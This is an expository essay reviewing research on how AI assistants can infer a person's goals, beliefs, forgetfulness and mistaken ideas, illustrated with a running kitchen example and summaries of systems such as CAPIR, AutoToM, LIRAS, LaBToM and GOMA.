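In a maze with m free squares, the player, the dog and n ghosts can be arranged in about m^(n+2) ways. With 100 squares and three ghosts, that is ten billion states. Nguyen and colleagues divided the game into subtasks, each of which involves catching one ghost and ignores the others. A subtask in the same maze has about a million states, so all three have about three million. CAPIR uses value iteration to solve each subtask before the game starts.

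During the game, the dog only has to work out which ghost the player is after. It assumes that the player usually continues with the current subtask but sometimes switches. If $B_t(w_i)$ is the probability that the player is on subtask i at time t, and $T(w_j \to w_i)$ is the probability of moving from subtask j to subtask i, the update is

$$B_t(w_i) \propto P(a_t \mid w_i, s_{i,t}) \sum_j T(w_j \to w_i)\, B_{t-1}(w_j).$$

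The sum allows for a switch. The first factor then accounts for the player's latest action, using a version of the Boltzmann formula in which the player expects the best possible response from the dog.

Suppose Maya's subtasks are soup, salad and garlic bread, and the assistant gives soup a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues use, a player stays on the same subtask 80 per cent of the time. If the same is true of Maya, and she is equally likely to switch to either of the other subtasks, the probability of soup falls to 0.73 before she acts, and the others rise to 0.135 each. She then picks up the bread knife. The assistant gives that action a probability of 0.6 if she is making garlic bread and 0.05 if she is making soup or salad. Garlic bread is now the most likely subtask, with a probability of 0.65. If the assistant had not allowed for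 switching, it would have given garlic bread only 0.39 and would still be helping with the soup.

Twenty graduate students played five levels of the ghost game twice, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert human player, without knowing which was which. In the first three levels, they rated CAPIR's dog at least as good as the human's more than half the time, and they finished about as quickly with either. In the fifth level, which was larger, they took only 4.3 per cent longer with CAPIR's dog than with the human's.

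CAPIR did worse on the fourth level because one route through the maze led towards all three ghosts. Its dog started by giving each ghost an equal probability of being the target and needed several turns to identify the right one, while the human expert did so sooner. The submodels did not cause this delay, since the route would have been just as ambiguous under a complete model of the maze.

Dividing a task this way loses the connections between its parts. If the soup and the pastry both need butter, each submodel will represent all the butter as available. The designer also has to find a good division in advance, which is much easier for three ghosts than for everything Maya might do at home.

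### People simplify too

The person may be using a submodel of her own, as Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) argued in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Their work belongs to a line of research that treats a simplified model as a trade-off between how well it serves the task and how much thought it takes to use. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, cite this work as evidence that people's behaviour in planning tasks is consistent with using such simplified models, but add that it does little to explain how people arrive at them.

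If Maya plans with a simplified picture of her kitchen, an assistant can predict her next move without considering the facts she leaves out. It also needs to allow for her leaving out things she knows. Suppose she loaded the soup bowls into the dishwasher an hour ago and now walks to the bowl cupboard. She could say where the bowls are if asked, but she didn't use that fact in her plan. An assistant that assumes she plans with everything she knows will conclude that she wants something else from the cupboard, perhaps plates for a different dish.

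To predict what Maya will do, the assistant therefore needs the facts she is using to plan. To help her, it also needs the facts that affect the result, including those she has overlooked, which are often the most useful to mention. With an exact copy of her submodel, the assistant could predict her walk to the cupboard but would have no reason to empty the dishwasher.

### Writing a small program for each question

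Wong and colleagues propose that people build small models as they need them, and they built a system that does the same. They call the general design a Model Synthesis Architecture, or MSA. Let τ be a problem, K everything the reasoner knows and A the answer. Ideally, the reasoner would use all of K. The MSA instead selects a relevant part of it, K′, and builds a model M from that part:

$$P(A \mid \tau, K) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K') \approx P(A \mid M).$$

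Neither approximation is guaranteed to work. The first fails if the system leaves out something important when selecting what to model, and the second fails if its model of what it selected is inaccurate.

In the version that Wong and colleagues tested, M is a probabilistic program, a piece of code that makes random choices, so that each run produces one way things might have happened. The system builds and uses it in four steps:

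1. A language model translates the observations and questions into code. This code can refer to things that nothing defines yet, such as whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
2. The language model describes in ordinary language what else matters to the problem, and lists which quantities depend on which. It writes eight versions, scores them for relevance and keeps the best.
3. It turns that description into a program that defines everything the first step referred to. The system accepts the first program that runs.
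4. An inference algorithm runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the observations, and takes the answers from the runs that remain.

The problems were short stories about sports matches. In one, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but strains a shoulder muscle and can't pull as hard afterwards. The resulting program gives every athlete a 5 per cent chance of such an injury in each match, and reduces an injured athlete's pull to 70 per cent of its normal force in later matches. An athlete with a strength of 60 who makes 80 per cent effort would pull with a force of 48 when healthy and 33.6 when injured. If Kay loses the next match, the program treats the loss as weaker evidence that Kay is weak, because the injury could also explain it.

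Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and who would win next. People gave five answers to every question to show how uncertain they were. The first two experiments used 18 stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, with 78 participants, the stories explained how strength and effort determined the result. In the second, with 80, they mentioned strength and effort but left readers to work out the rest. For the third, 20 people wrote remarks that would change their predictions, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. Another 20 people judged nine stories that included such remarks.

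In all three experiments, the MSA's answers matched people's about as closely as the answers from one half of the participants matched those from the other half. The comparison systems used the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to answer the questions directly or after reasoning in words. They did about as well as the MSA on biathlon, worse on canoe racing and much worse on the stories with added remarks. They often overreacted to surprises. After one unexpected defeat, they might rate a frequent winner below the athlete who had usually lost. The MSA's programs weighed that defeat against all the earlier wins.

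The third experiment is the closest to Maya's kitchen, where anything might turn out to matter, but it was more controlled than it sounds. Wong and colleagues kept nine of the 81 remarks they collected, choosing ones about a single athlete and a single event or trait and leaving out general ones, such as that it was raining. They also gave the system worked examples from the other sports before it wrote each program. The system had trouble with remarks about timing, such as an ankle injury in the fourth match, until they gave it an example of how to represent the order of events. It could then model effects before, during or after an event, so it was better at recombining familiar parts than at inventing new ones.

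The programs also varied too little. In the canoe races, the MSA's answers hardly changed when the story left out how effort and strength worked together, while people's answers did change, apparently because people filled the gap in different ways. An assistant with this weakness might settle on one explanation of Maya's behaviour when several are reasonable.

All these scores measure how closely the system's answers match people's, which can be wrong. The human answers were also noisy, and Llama 3.1 70B is now an old model. Wong and colleagues expected stronger reasoning models to be better both at answering the questions directly and at writing programs, so they left open which approach would improve more.

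### Building a model of a person from a description

The sports programs contain no planning, but an assistant watching Maya needs a model of someone who acts for reasons. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that builds such a model from a written description of a situation and a series of pictures.

LIRAS first has a language model turn the description into rules in a standard planning language. The rules cover the kinds of objects present, what can be true of them and what each action changes. The language model then writes a model of the person, including her possible goals, what she might believe at the start, what she can see and how much effort each action takes. A vision-language model reads the pictures and records what is in each square of the scene, and LIRAS uses this record to work out what the person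 did. Finally, an extension of Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers her mental states from her actions.

LIRAS includes only the mental states that the situation requires. If the description says that Maya's fridge has a solid door, LIRAS can give her a belief about what is inside. It can leave that belief out if the door is glass, because her belief would always match what is there.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on two tasks from earlier psychology experiments and on five versions of the keys-and-gems game. In one psychology task, observers watch a student walk around a campus and infer which food trucks he likes and where he thinks they are parked. In the other, they infer which kinds of ground an astronaut finds tiring and which packages he values. The table gives each system's correlation with people's judgments. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model from 2025. The last column shows a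 version of LIRAS that built its model as usual but did not run the inference algorithm. Instead, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small language model that had written the model, answered the questions.

| What observers judged | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without its inference step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
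| Astronaut: effort of crossing ground | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems: two players working together | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS on three of the nine measures, although Ying and colleagues claim in their abstract that LIRAS outperforms the best existing models in every domain. LIRAS was far more consistent, with an average of 0.77 against o3's 0.63. The last column averages only 0.24, so a good submodel did little to help a small language model that couldn't reason with it reliably. Much stronger models have appeared since, and we can't tell from these figures how they would do.

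The game with reusable keys shows how one sentence can change what an action means. A player walks up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people conclude that the player probably wants gem B, because a player who wanted another gem could have taken a closer blue key on the left. If the same key can open several doors, the key on the right also gives access to gem A, so people consider A and B almost equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the language models it was compared with still chose B. Likewise, if Maya says that the blender is broken, taking out the sieve becomes weaker evidence that she cares about removing tough bits of mushroom.

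LIRAS had an easier selection to make than a kitchen assistant would, because whoever wrote its descriptions had already decided most of what was relevant. The descriptions listed the available actions and the size of the grid, explained rules that people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building, and contained little that didn't matter. Nobody will write such a description of Maya's evening, so a household version would need something like the second step of the MSA to produce one. LIRAS also reads a scene square by square, which works only for simple grids.

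### Starting with the fewest mental variables

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about what people in a story or video want, believe or will do. The system starts with the smallest model that might answer the question and enlarges the model only if the answer is too uncertain.

In AutoToM, a language model first lists the events in order and proposes which mental variables to include at the last step. It can choose from the person's goal, her belief, what she has observed and, when the question involves several people, her beliefs about what the others think. The language model suggests a few possible values for each variable, and AutoToM drops the implausible ones. The language model then estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, such as how likely someone with a certain goal and belief would be to open the fridge. Unlike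 LIRAS, AutoToM doesn't compute a plan to get these probabilities. It combines them using Bayes' rule to get an answer.

The system scores each model M for a question q by

$$U(M,q) = -H(q) - \alpha\,|M|.$$

H(q) is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and about 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables in the model, and α, set to 0.02, is the penalty for each one. If the score is below −0.693, AutoToM adds the variable that raises it most. If no variable raises the score enough, AutoToM includes the previous event and tries again.

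In one of the test stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are still fresh. The first model includes what she observed and what she believes, but this doesn't settle whether she noticed the damage, so the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just too low. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes her action into account. Someone with that goal is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97. The entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.135, and the score rises to −0.195 despite the penalty for a third variable.

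In another example, a man named Mark searches a flat for salmon over 23 steps. In the last step, he reaches for the microwave door. From that step alone, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 that he thinks there may be salmon inside, so it doesn't analyze the other 22 steps.

AutoToM's threshold for stopping is low. With three mental variables and two possible answers, it can stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 67 per cent. That may be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the system has to pick an answer, but an assistant should be more certain before it pours cream into the soup.

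Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, using GPT-4o as the language model. It answered 80.9 per cent correctly on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. The average was 82.7 per cent with models that people had specified by hand for each set, so choosing the variables automatically lowered accuracy by less than two points. These scores come from the first version of the work, from February 2025. Zhang and colleagues presented a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

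They also tested the system with parts of the selection removed. The table lists results for MMToM-QA separately because its questions, about people searching for things at home, are the closest to an assistant's work.

| Variant | Average correct | Correct on household questions | Thousands of tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.9% | 75.5% | 11.3 |
| First proposal only, no added variables | 76.9% | 76.2% | 11.0 |
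| Goals, beliefs and observations always included | 72.0% | 79.8% | 15.0 |
| Last event only | 68.7% | 74.3% | 7.2 |
| All events | 78.0% | 76.5% | 21.6 |

Choosing the variables and events for each question gave the best average with about half the computation needed to use every event. On the household questions, however, a fixed model with goals, beliefs and observations beat the full system by more than four points, probably because nearly all of these questions involve someone who can't see everything and is looking for something. A designer who knows that a kitchen assistant will always face such situations could keep goals and beliefs in the model for every question. AutoToM answered 89 per cent of the household questions about beliefs correctly, but only 62 per cent of those about goals.

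AutoToM selects which kinds of mental state and which past events to model, while the MSA selects which facts about the world to include. An assistant would need to do both, since it has to decide that Maya's beliefs matter and that she has beliefs about the cream.

### When the submodel leaves out something that matters

A submodel can't represent uncertainty about a fact it doesn't contain. Omitting a relevant fact can therefore make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer, and the assistant may have no sign that anything is missing.

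For example, suppose Maya walks to the fridge, which has milk but no cream, and that beforehand she was equally likely to be making a white sauce or a cream soup. She would go to the fridge with probability 0.9 if she were making the sauce, and with probability 0.05 if she were making the soup and knew there was no cream. A submodel that includes her goal but not her belief assumes she knows this, so it gives the sauce a probability of 0.95. If the submodel also includes her belief, with an even chance that she thinks there is cream, the probability that she would go to the fridge if she were making soup rises to 0.475, and the probability of the sauce drops to 0.65.

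The second answer is better, but AutoToM gives the first a higher score. The smaller model scores −0.23, while the larger one scores −0.68 because adding the belief increases both the uncertainty and the number of variables. AutoToM would include her belief only if the language model had put it into the first proposal. The score works well when a missing variable leaves the answer uncertain, as in Kavya's case, but it misleads the assistant when including the variable should make the answer less certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes misses a relevant mental variable.

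The other systems have no better way to detect an omission. The MSA has a language model score eight descriptions for relevance, which helps if at least one of them mentions the missing fact and scores higher for it. After that, the MSA checks only that the program runs, and a program that leaves out the cream will still run. LIRAS rewrites its model until it runs and otherwise relies on the description being complete. CAPIR relies on its designer to avoid omissions.

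One remedy is to write several submodels independently and compare them. If three out of ten include Maya's belief about the cream, averaging their answers lowers the probability of the sauce only from 0.95 to 0.86. The disagreement is more useful than the average because it shows that the answer depends on something the assistant could ask about. Wong and colleagues suggest that later work consider several models at once. Doing so would require more varied submodels than their system produced, because submodels with the same gap will agree with one another.

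The assistant could also use Bobu and colleagues' method of watching for behaviour that none of its hypotheses explains well. This would catch some omissions. If the submodel left out the dishwasher, Maya's trip to the empty bowl cupboard might seem pointless whichever dish she was making, and the assistant could then look for a missing fact. The method would not catch the missing cream, because making a white sauce already explains her walk to the fridge.

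None of this makes the complete model a better choice. A designer would have to choose its facts too, and the 12 facts about Maya's kitchen already leave out the dishwasher. With a submodel, the assistant can at least revise its choice of facts during the evening. The guest's allergy can stay on the separate list of standing constraints, whatever the submodel contains.

### The reduced count

Suppose the assistant has narrowed Maya's dinner to mushroom soup, lasagne or cauliflower cheese, and tracks only whether there is cream, whether there is stock and whether there is cheese. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 possible states. With three particles per belief, as before, Maya could hold C(10, 3) = 120 different beliefs about those states. Three dishes, eight states and 120 beliefs make 2,880 combinations, compared with 9.4 × 10¹⁴ for the full kitchen. The assistant also has only 24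 pairs of goal and state to plan for, down from 81,920.

The table shows how the total grows as the assistant keeps more facts. The times are estimates based on the speeds that Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured when they listed every hypothesis in their gem mazes.

| Facts kept | States | Possible beliefs | Combinations with three dishes | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 120 | 2,880 | 2 to 10 seconds |
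| 4 | 16 | 816 | 39,168 | 33 seconds to 2 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 5,984 | 574,464 | 8 to 32 minutes |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3,700 to 15,000 years |

Each of the first few facts added multiplies the work by about 14. Going back to all 20 dishes while keeping three facts would multiply it by less than seven, to 19,200 combinations. So the assistant can consider many dishes but only a few facts, even though a missing fact can mislead it as badly as a missing dish. If it can see whether there is cream, stock and cheese, only Maya's goal and beliefs remain uncertain. That leaves 360 combinations, which take about a second or less.

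These times don't include building the submodel. AutoToM makes about 30 calls to a language model for each question, which would take longer than checking 360 combinations. The assistant can reuse the submodel for every action it covers, until Maya turns to the lunches and the assistant needs a different set of facts.

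## How can the assistant represent what the person believes, including mistakes?

Even in the reduced kitchen, most of the assistant's hypotheses come from what Maya might believe. The assistant could stop tracking her beliefs and assume that she knows whatever it knows, but it would then misread her trip to the fridge for cream that isn't there.

### One trip, several explanations

Take the earlier example of a fridge with milk but no cream, where Maya is equally likely to be making a white sauce or a cream soup, and equally likely to think there is cream or to know there is none. She goes to the fridge with probability 0.9, unless she is making the soup and knows there is no cream, when the probability is 0.05. Once she sets off, the four combinations have these probabilities:

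| | Thinks there is cream | Knows there is none |
|---|---|---|
| White sauce | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Cream soup | 32.7% | 1.8% |

Her trip to the fridge raises the probability that she is mistaken from 50 to 65 per cent, and it also makes that probability depend on her goal. If she now says she is making soup, it rises to 95 per cent, because someone making soup would be very unlikely to go to the fridge unless she expected to find cream there. An assistant that stored separate estimates of her goal and her belief would leave the probability at 65 per cent.

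If the assistant assumes that Maya knows what it knows, it removes the whole column in which she thinks there is cream. This is why the submodel without her belief gave the white sauce a probability of 95 per cent. The assistant also has no reason to mention the cream, since in its model she already knows there is none. The same applies to every other fact, so an assistant built on this assumption may fetch and chop well but will never tell her anything. If she keeps searching behind the milk, it has to treat the search as random error or as a sign that she wants something else.

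### When the person does know

Assuming that a person's beliefs match the true state works well when they do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, using a version of the keys-and-gems game with some keys hidden in boxes. The player knew what was in each box, but the observers didn't. Because the player's belief always matched the true state, the belief terms dropped out of the joint posterior, and the model had to infer only the goal and the state.

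In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which is needed for only one of the four gems. That gem also requires a blue key, so when the player walks past box 1, observers conclude that box 1 has no blue key. The model's judgments correlated with those of 100 people who rated such scenarios, at 0.93 for the player's goals and 0.92 for statements about the player's beliefs.

An assistant that couldn't see into the fridge could learn from Maya in the same way. If she is making soup and heads straight for the fridge, there is probably cream in it. This approach also saves a lot of computation. In the full kitchen, only the 81,920 pairs of goal and state remain, which would take between one and five minutes per action at the speeds quoted earlier. But if Maya mistakenly believes there is cream, the assistant will still infer that there is.

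### A finite set of graded beliefs

Ying and colleagues computed the joint posterior for their gem mazes using a system called the language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind, or LaBToM. LaBToM models the player as having one of a finite set of graded beliefs about where the keys are.

To test these inferences, Ying and colleagues showed people 20 scenarios in which the player might be ignorant or wrong about the boxes. Forty-two people wrote sentences about what the player believed, and nearly 200 others rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. A language model translated each sentence into a formula about probabilities. For example, the formula for a player who thinks a key "might" be in a box requires the player to assign that a probability of at least 0.20. The minimum is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". Ying and colleagues chose these thresholds to fit the human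 ratings.

LaBToM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. When Ying and colleagues built in the assumption that the player knew where the keys were, the correlation fell to 0.10. A model with that assumption had scored 0.92 in the earlier experiment, so the assumption's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the person is well informed. A version that allowed false beliefs but no planning for keys scored 0.40. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 0.52 at best, even when given a written account of each scene and sample human ratings. It often rated implausible statements highly.

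These scores measure how closely LaBToM agrees with onlookers. Ying and colleagues made up the scenarios, so the ratings can't show how well LaBToM would infer a real player's beliefs.

The beliefs are also coarse. Their probabilities start out in steps of a third, so "believes" and "is certain" both require a probability of 1, and LaBToM can't distinguish them at the start. The difference matters in a kitchen, because someone who is fairly sure but not certain that she has cream may check before she starts the soup. LaBToM also plans as though the player's uncertainty will disappear after the next move, so it gives no value to moves that only gather information. If Maya crossed the room just to read her shopping list, the trip would look like a mistake under this model.

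Ying and colleagues say that the method doesn't scale easily to large sets of beliefs. They suggest that people may cope by considering only the beliefs active in someone's mind at the time, which is similar to tracking only active goals. AutoToM takes a step in this direction by choosing which mental variables to include.

### Sensible action on a faulty memory

A player in LaBToM can start with a false belief but never forgets what she has seen. Maya, however, might see that there is no cream, forget, and go back for it ten minutes later. A Boltzmann model treats this as a random mistake, so it doesn't help the assistant predict when she will make another.

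Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, treat such behaviour as a sensible response to a faulty memory. Their simulated person keeps a copy of everything she has seen and done, $\tilde h_t$, which decays over time:

$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

Here θ stands for how forgetful she is, not for her goal. She recomputes her belief from the observations she still remembers, so forgetting an old one changes what she believes now. She then chooses the best actions given that belief and her forgetfulness.

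Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated maze. The person has to look at an object in one room, then walk to the end of the maze that has the matching object. At each step, she loses each memory of the object with probability θ. With perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4, she looks for longer before leaving, and at 0.7 she goes back to check. At θ = 1, she guesses without looking.

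Looking repeatedly makes sense for a forgetful person. At θ = 0.4, the memory of a single look survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. If she looks once in each of three successive steps, and the memories are now three, two and one steps old, the chance that at least one survives is about 0.80.

The assistant has to infer both how forgetful the person is and what she remembers. Zhu and colleagues do this with a nested particle filter. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ, with its own set of inner particles, which are simulated memories. At every step, the filter lets the simulated memories decay, computes the belief each memory would produce, and weights the memory by how well that belief predicts the person's action. A value of θ gains weight if its simulated memories predict the action well.

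Suppose Maya is making cream soup and saw earlier that there was no cream in the fridge. The assistant considers two equally likely levels of forgetfulness. At the lower level, 20 per cent of the simulated memories have lost what she saw, and at the higher level 90 per cent have. She goes back to the fridge with probability 0.8 if she has forgotten and 0.1 if she remembers. Her overall probability of going back is therefore 0.24 at the lower level and 0.73 at the higher one. If she does go back, the probability that she is very forgetful rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability that she has forgotten about the cream rises from 0.55 to 0.91.

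In the maze, the average error in estimating θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and ended below 0.01 after 100. The filter also takes little compute to run, but only because Zhu and colleagues had already trained a separate policy for each of 11 levels of forgetfulness.

The assistant could then do nothing, remind the person of something she had seen, or tell her what to do, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It mostly did nothing for people with good memories. It gave reminders to moderately forgetful people, usually just before they had to choose a direction. It gave more direct advice when θ was 0.9 or above, because those people would probably forget a reminder before they could use it.

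These people were all simulated using the same model the assistant used. They all had the same known goal and believed every reminder. The results show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but not that real people forget this way.

### A wrong idea of how things work

Maya may know what is in her kitchen and still be wrong about what her actions will do. Suppose she has a new hob and turns the dial to 6 because that gave a gentle simmer on her old one. On the new hob, that setting makes the soup boil over. An assistant that assumes she understands the dial will conclude that she wants the soup to boil.

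In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) models people as acting rationally on mistaken beliefs about how the world works. One experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy's method searched for physics settings under which people's poor play would have been closer to optimal. The simulated physics it found ran more slowly than the real game, as though the players expected to have more time.

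During play, the system used this picture to work out where a player thought an action a would take the spacecraft. It then substituted an action a′ that would really take it there:

$$T_{\text{real}}(s, a') \approx T_{\text{believed}}(s, a).$$

Players landed more often and crashed less with this help. In the kitchen, the assistant would work out that Maya expects a simmer, then turn the dial to 3.

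Another of Reddy's methods changes what people see so that they form more accurate beliefs. In Lunar Lander, it learned how each player responded to the tilt indicator and usually exaggerated the tilt, which helped players keep the spacecraft more level. In a racing game with a delayed picture, it showed a prediction of the present scene instead of the outdated one. In a simulation of a blind person finding their way indoors, the person could take in only one object at a time, so the method named the object that would best show them where they were. To avoid overwhelming Maya, an assistant has to make the same kind of choice about which fact to mention.

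### Tracking only the differences that change the plan

Maya and the assistant will disagree about many things that have no bearing on dinner. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, present a system that looks for the disagreements that affect what the partners will do. GOMA predicts the person's next action from samples of her possible goals and beliefs, then predicts it again as though she had learned some fact $s_n$ from the assistant. The value of telling her is the difference between the two predictions, minus the cost C of speaking:

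$$R(\text{share } s_n) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_H^{\text{after}} \,\|\, \pi_H^{\text{before}}\big) - C.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same. GOMA scores questions with a matching formula, based on how much the person's answer would change the assistant's own plan. If nothing it could say scores above zero, GOMA stays silent.

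Suppose the probability that Maya goes to the fridge next is 0.9, but would fall to 0.1 if the assistant told her there is no cream. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, about 1.76, which exceeds a penalty of 0.5 for speaking, so the assistant should tell her. If the news that the dishwasher is running would lower the probability only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002 and the assistant should keep quiet.

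Ying, Jha and colleagues tested GOMA in a simulated household and in Overcooked, a cooking game they altered so that neither partner could see into the other's room. In one household scene, a person who needed plates opened the fridge, and the assistant told them that the plates were on the coffee table. Simulated people working alone took about 56 per cent more steps than those working with GOMA in the household, and about 45 per cent more in the cooking game. The cooking game was also scored on a measure that included steps, messages and a penalty for cold food, with lower scores being better. An assistant that followed a fixed rule for giving and requesting updates scored 72, one that never spoke scored 65, and GOMA scored 58.

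Twelve people also used the household system, and they rated GOMA above the alternatives. An assistant that shared facts regardless of the goal had helped simulated people slightly, but it helped real people no more than a silent one did, because they stopped paying attention to it. Irrelevant remarks therefore take up time and may also cause people to miss the remark about the allergy.

GOMA scores a fact by how much it would change the plan, without considering how much good the change would do. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Maya will add walnuts, and that mentioning her guest's allergy would reduce it to zero. The divergence is only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, so at the same cost of 0.5 the assistant would say nothing. Yet it might interrupt her to mention that another jar of stock is one step nearer than the one she was going to fetch. Standing constraints such as the allergy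 therefore need the separate check described earlier, or a score that includes the size of the loss.

### When behaviour fits more than one explanation

Three of the four combinations in the table for Maya's trip ended with equal probability because they began equal and predicted the trip equally well. In general, if the assistant can see the state of the kitchen, its relative confidence in two pairs of goal and belief is

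$$\frac{P(g,b \mid a_{1:T})}{P(g',b' \mid a_{1:T})} = \frac{P(g,b)}{P(g',b')}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(a_t \mid b_t, g)}{P(a_t \mid b'_t, g')}.$$

If both pairs predict every action equally well, each factor in the product is 1, so the assistant's relative confidence in the two pairs stays the same however long it watches. This is the identification problem, and more computation does not help solve it.

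Milder cases of this ambiguity appear in the experiments. A player who walks away from a box may be sure that it is empty or may just think another box is a better choice. In Zhu and colleagues' maze, a person with a forgetfulness of 0.4 behaved for a while much like one at 0.6, so the filter took time to distinguish the two and settle on the right value.

When several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, assumptions can help the assistant choose between them. Zhu and colleagues fixed the person's goal, so they had only her memory to infer. Reddy found that a simulated user's mistakes were much easier to learn when the user mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from place to place. Without assumptions like these, almost anything Maya does makes sense under some belief. If she pours the soup down the sink, she may want an empty pan,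 or she may think there is glass in the soup. Allowing too many strange beliefs also weakens the warning sign that Bobu and colleagues use, because some hypothesis will always make her look rational.

The assistant can separate them faster by asking Maya what she is making. If she says soup, she is almost certainly mistaken about the cream. If she says white sauce, her belief about the cream doesn't matter. Asking whether she thinks there is cream would be less useful, because if she said yes, the sauce and the soup would still be equally likely.

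Watching her do other tasks helps the assistant most with mistakes that last. When she boils an egg, her goal is obvious, so the assistant can attribute a surprising dial setting to her beliefs about how the hob works. It can then use this when she cooks something unfamiliar. Reddy showed in simulation that an algorithm can learn what a user wants from misguided behaviour if it has a model of the user's mistaken beliefs about the world. Learning about a mistaken belief about cream helps less with later tasks, because the belief may last only until she opens the fridge.

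### Requests based on a wrong idea of the assistant

Maya also has beliefs about what the assistant can do, and they affect what she asks for. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for tea. The person wants it made with good leaves, which are out of easy reach, but instead of saying so, she describes a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it and takes them down. The robot can't climb ladders. If it makes tea in the easiest way, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

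Their method runs the person's plan in her own model of the robot, where it succeeds, and looks at the result. Everything she wants must be true in that final state, though much of the state may be incidental. If the robot can produce all of it by some other route, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it has to find out which conditions matter, and it estimates this from the effort in her plan:

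$$P(f \text{ is part of the goal}) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,\lvert C(\pi_H) - C(\pi^*_f)\rvert\big).$$

$C(\pi_H)$ is the cost of the plan she gave. $C(\pi^*_f)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan, in her model, that makes tea and also makes condition f true. Suppose her plan takes eight steps, tea with good leaves takes at least eight, and tea with the kettle left on the back ring takes at least five. With β at 1, the good leaves get a weight of 1 and the kettle's position gets about 0.05, because wanting the kettle there would not explain the three extra steps. Wanting to use the ladder would also explain them, so the robot has to ask whether she would mind if it didn't use one.

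Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, each with part of the goal removed and some of the rules deleted from the person's model. In 13 of them, the method found a suitable plan without asking any questions. In the others it sometimes asked many, averaging 29 in one problem with 55 possible conditions. A program answered the questions, always correctly.

The method also assumes that the robot already knows what the person believes about it. Maya's assistant would have to infer her beliefs too, and it could easily confuse a preference with a misunderstanding. If she asks it to chop the onions by hand, she may dislike machine-chopped onions or may not know that the assistant can use the food processor.

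### Correcting a belief or working around it

The assistant can tell Maya that there is no cream, or it can make her mistake harmless without telling her, perhaps by sending for some. Sending for cream requires a good guess about her goal, because the cream will be wasted if she is making white sauce. Telling her depends much less on that guess, since she can change her plan if she is making soup and loses only a few seconds if she is making the sauce. Her reaction also helps with the identification problem, because someone making sauce will carry on and take the milk.

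A correction can also be useful long after the assistant gives it. If the assistant supplies cream without saying anything, Maya won't learn that she had run out and may leave it off her shopping list. If the assistant always turns down the dial for her, she won't learn how the hob works and will burn the soup when she cooks alone. Once she does learn, an assistant that still turns down the dial will spoil a correct setting. Reddy's exaggerated tilt indicator carries a similar risk, because a player who gets used to it may misread an ordinary one.

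Working around a mistake makes more sense when there is no time to explain, as when the soup is about to boil over, or when the person wouldn't remember the explanation, as in Zhu and colleagues' cases with the most forgetting. It also makes sense for small mistakes that won't happen again. But the assistant should make its changes easy to notice and undo, since Maya may have turned the dial to 6 because she wanted the soup to boil.

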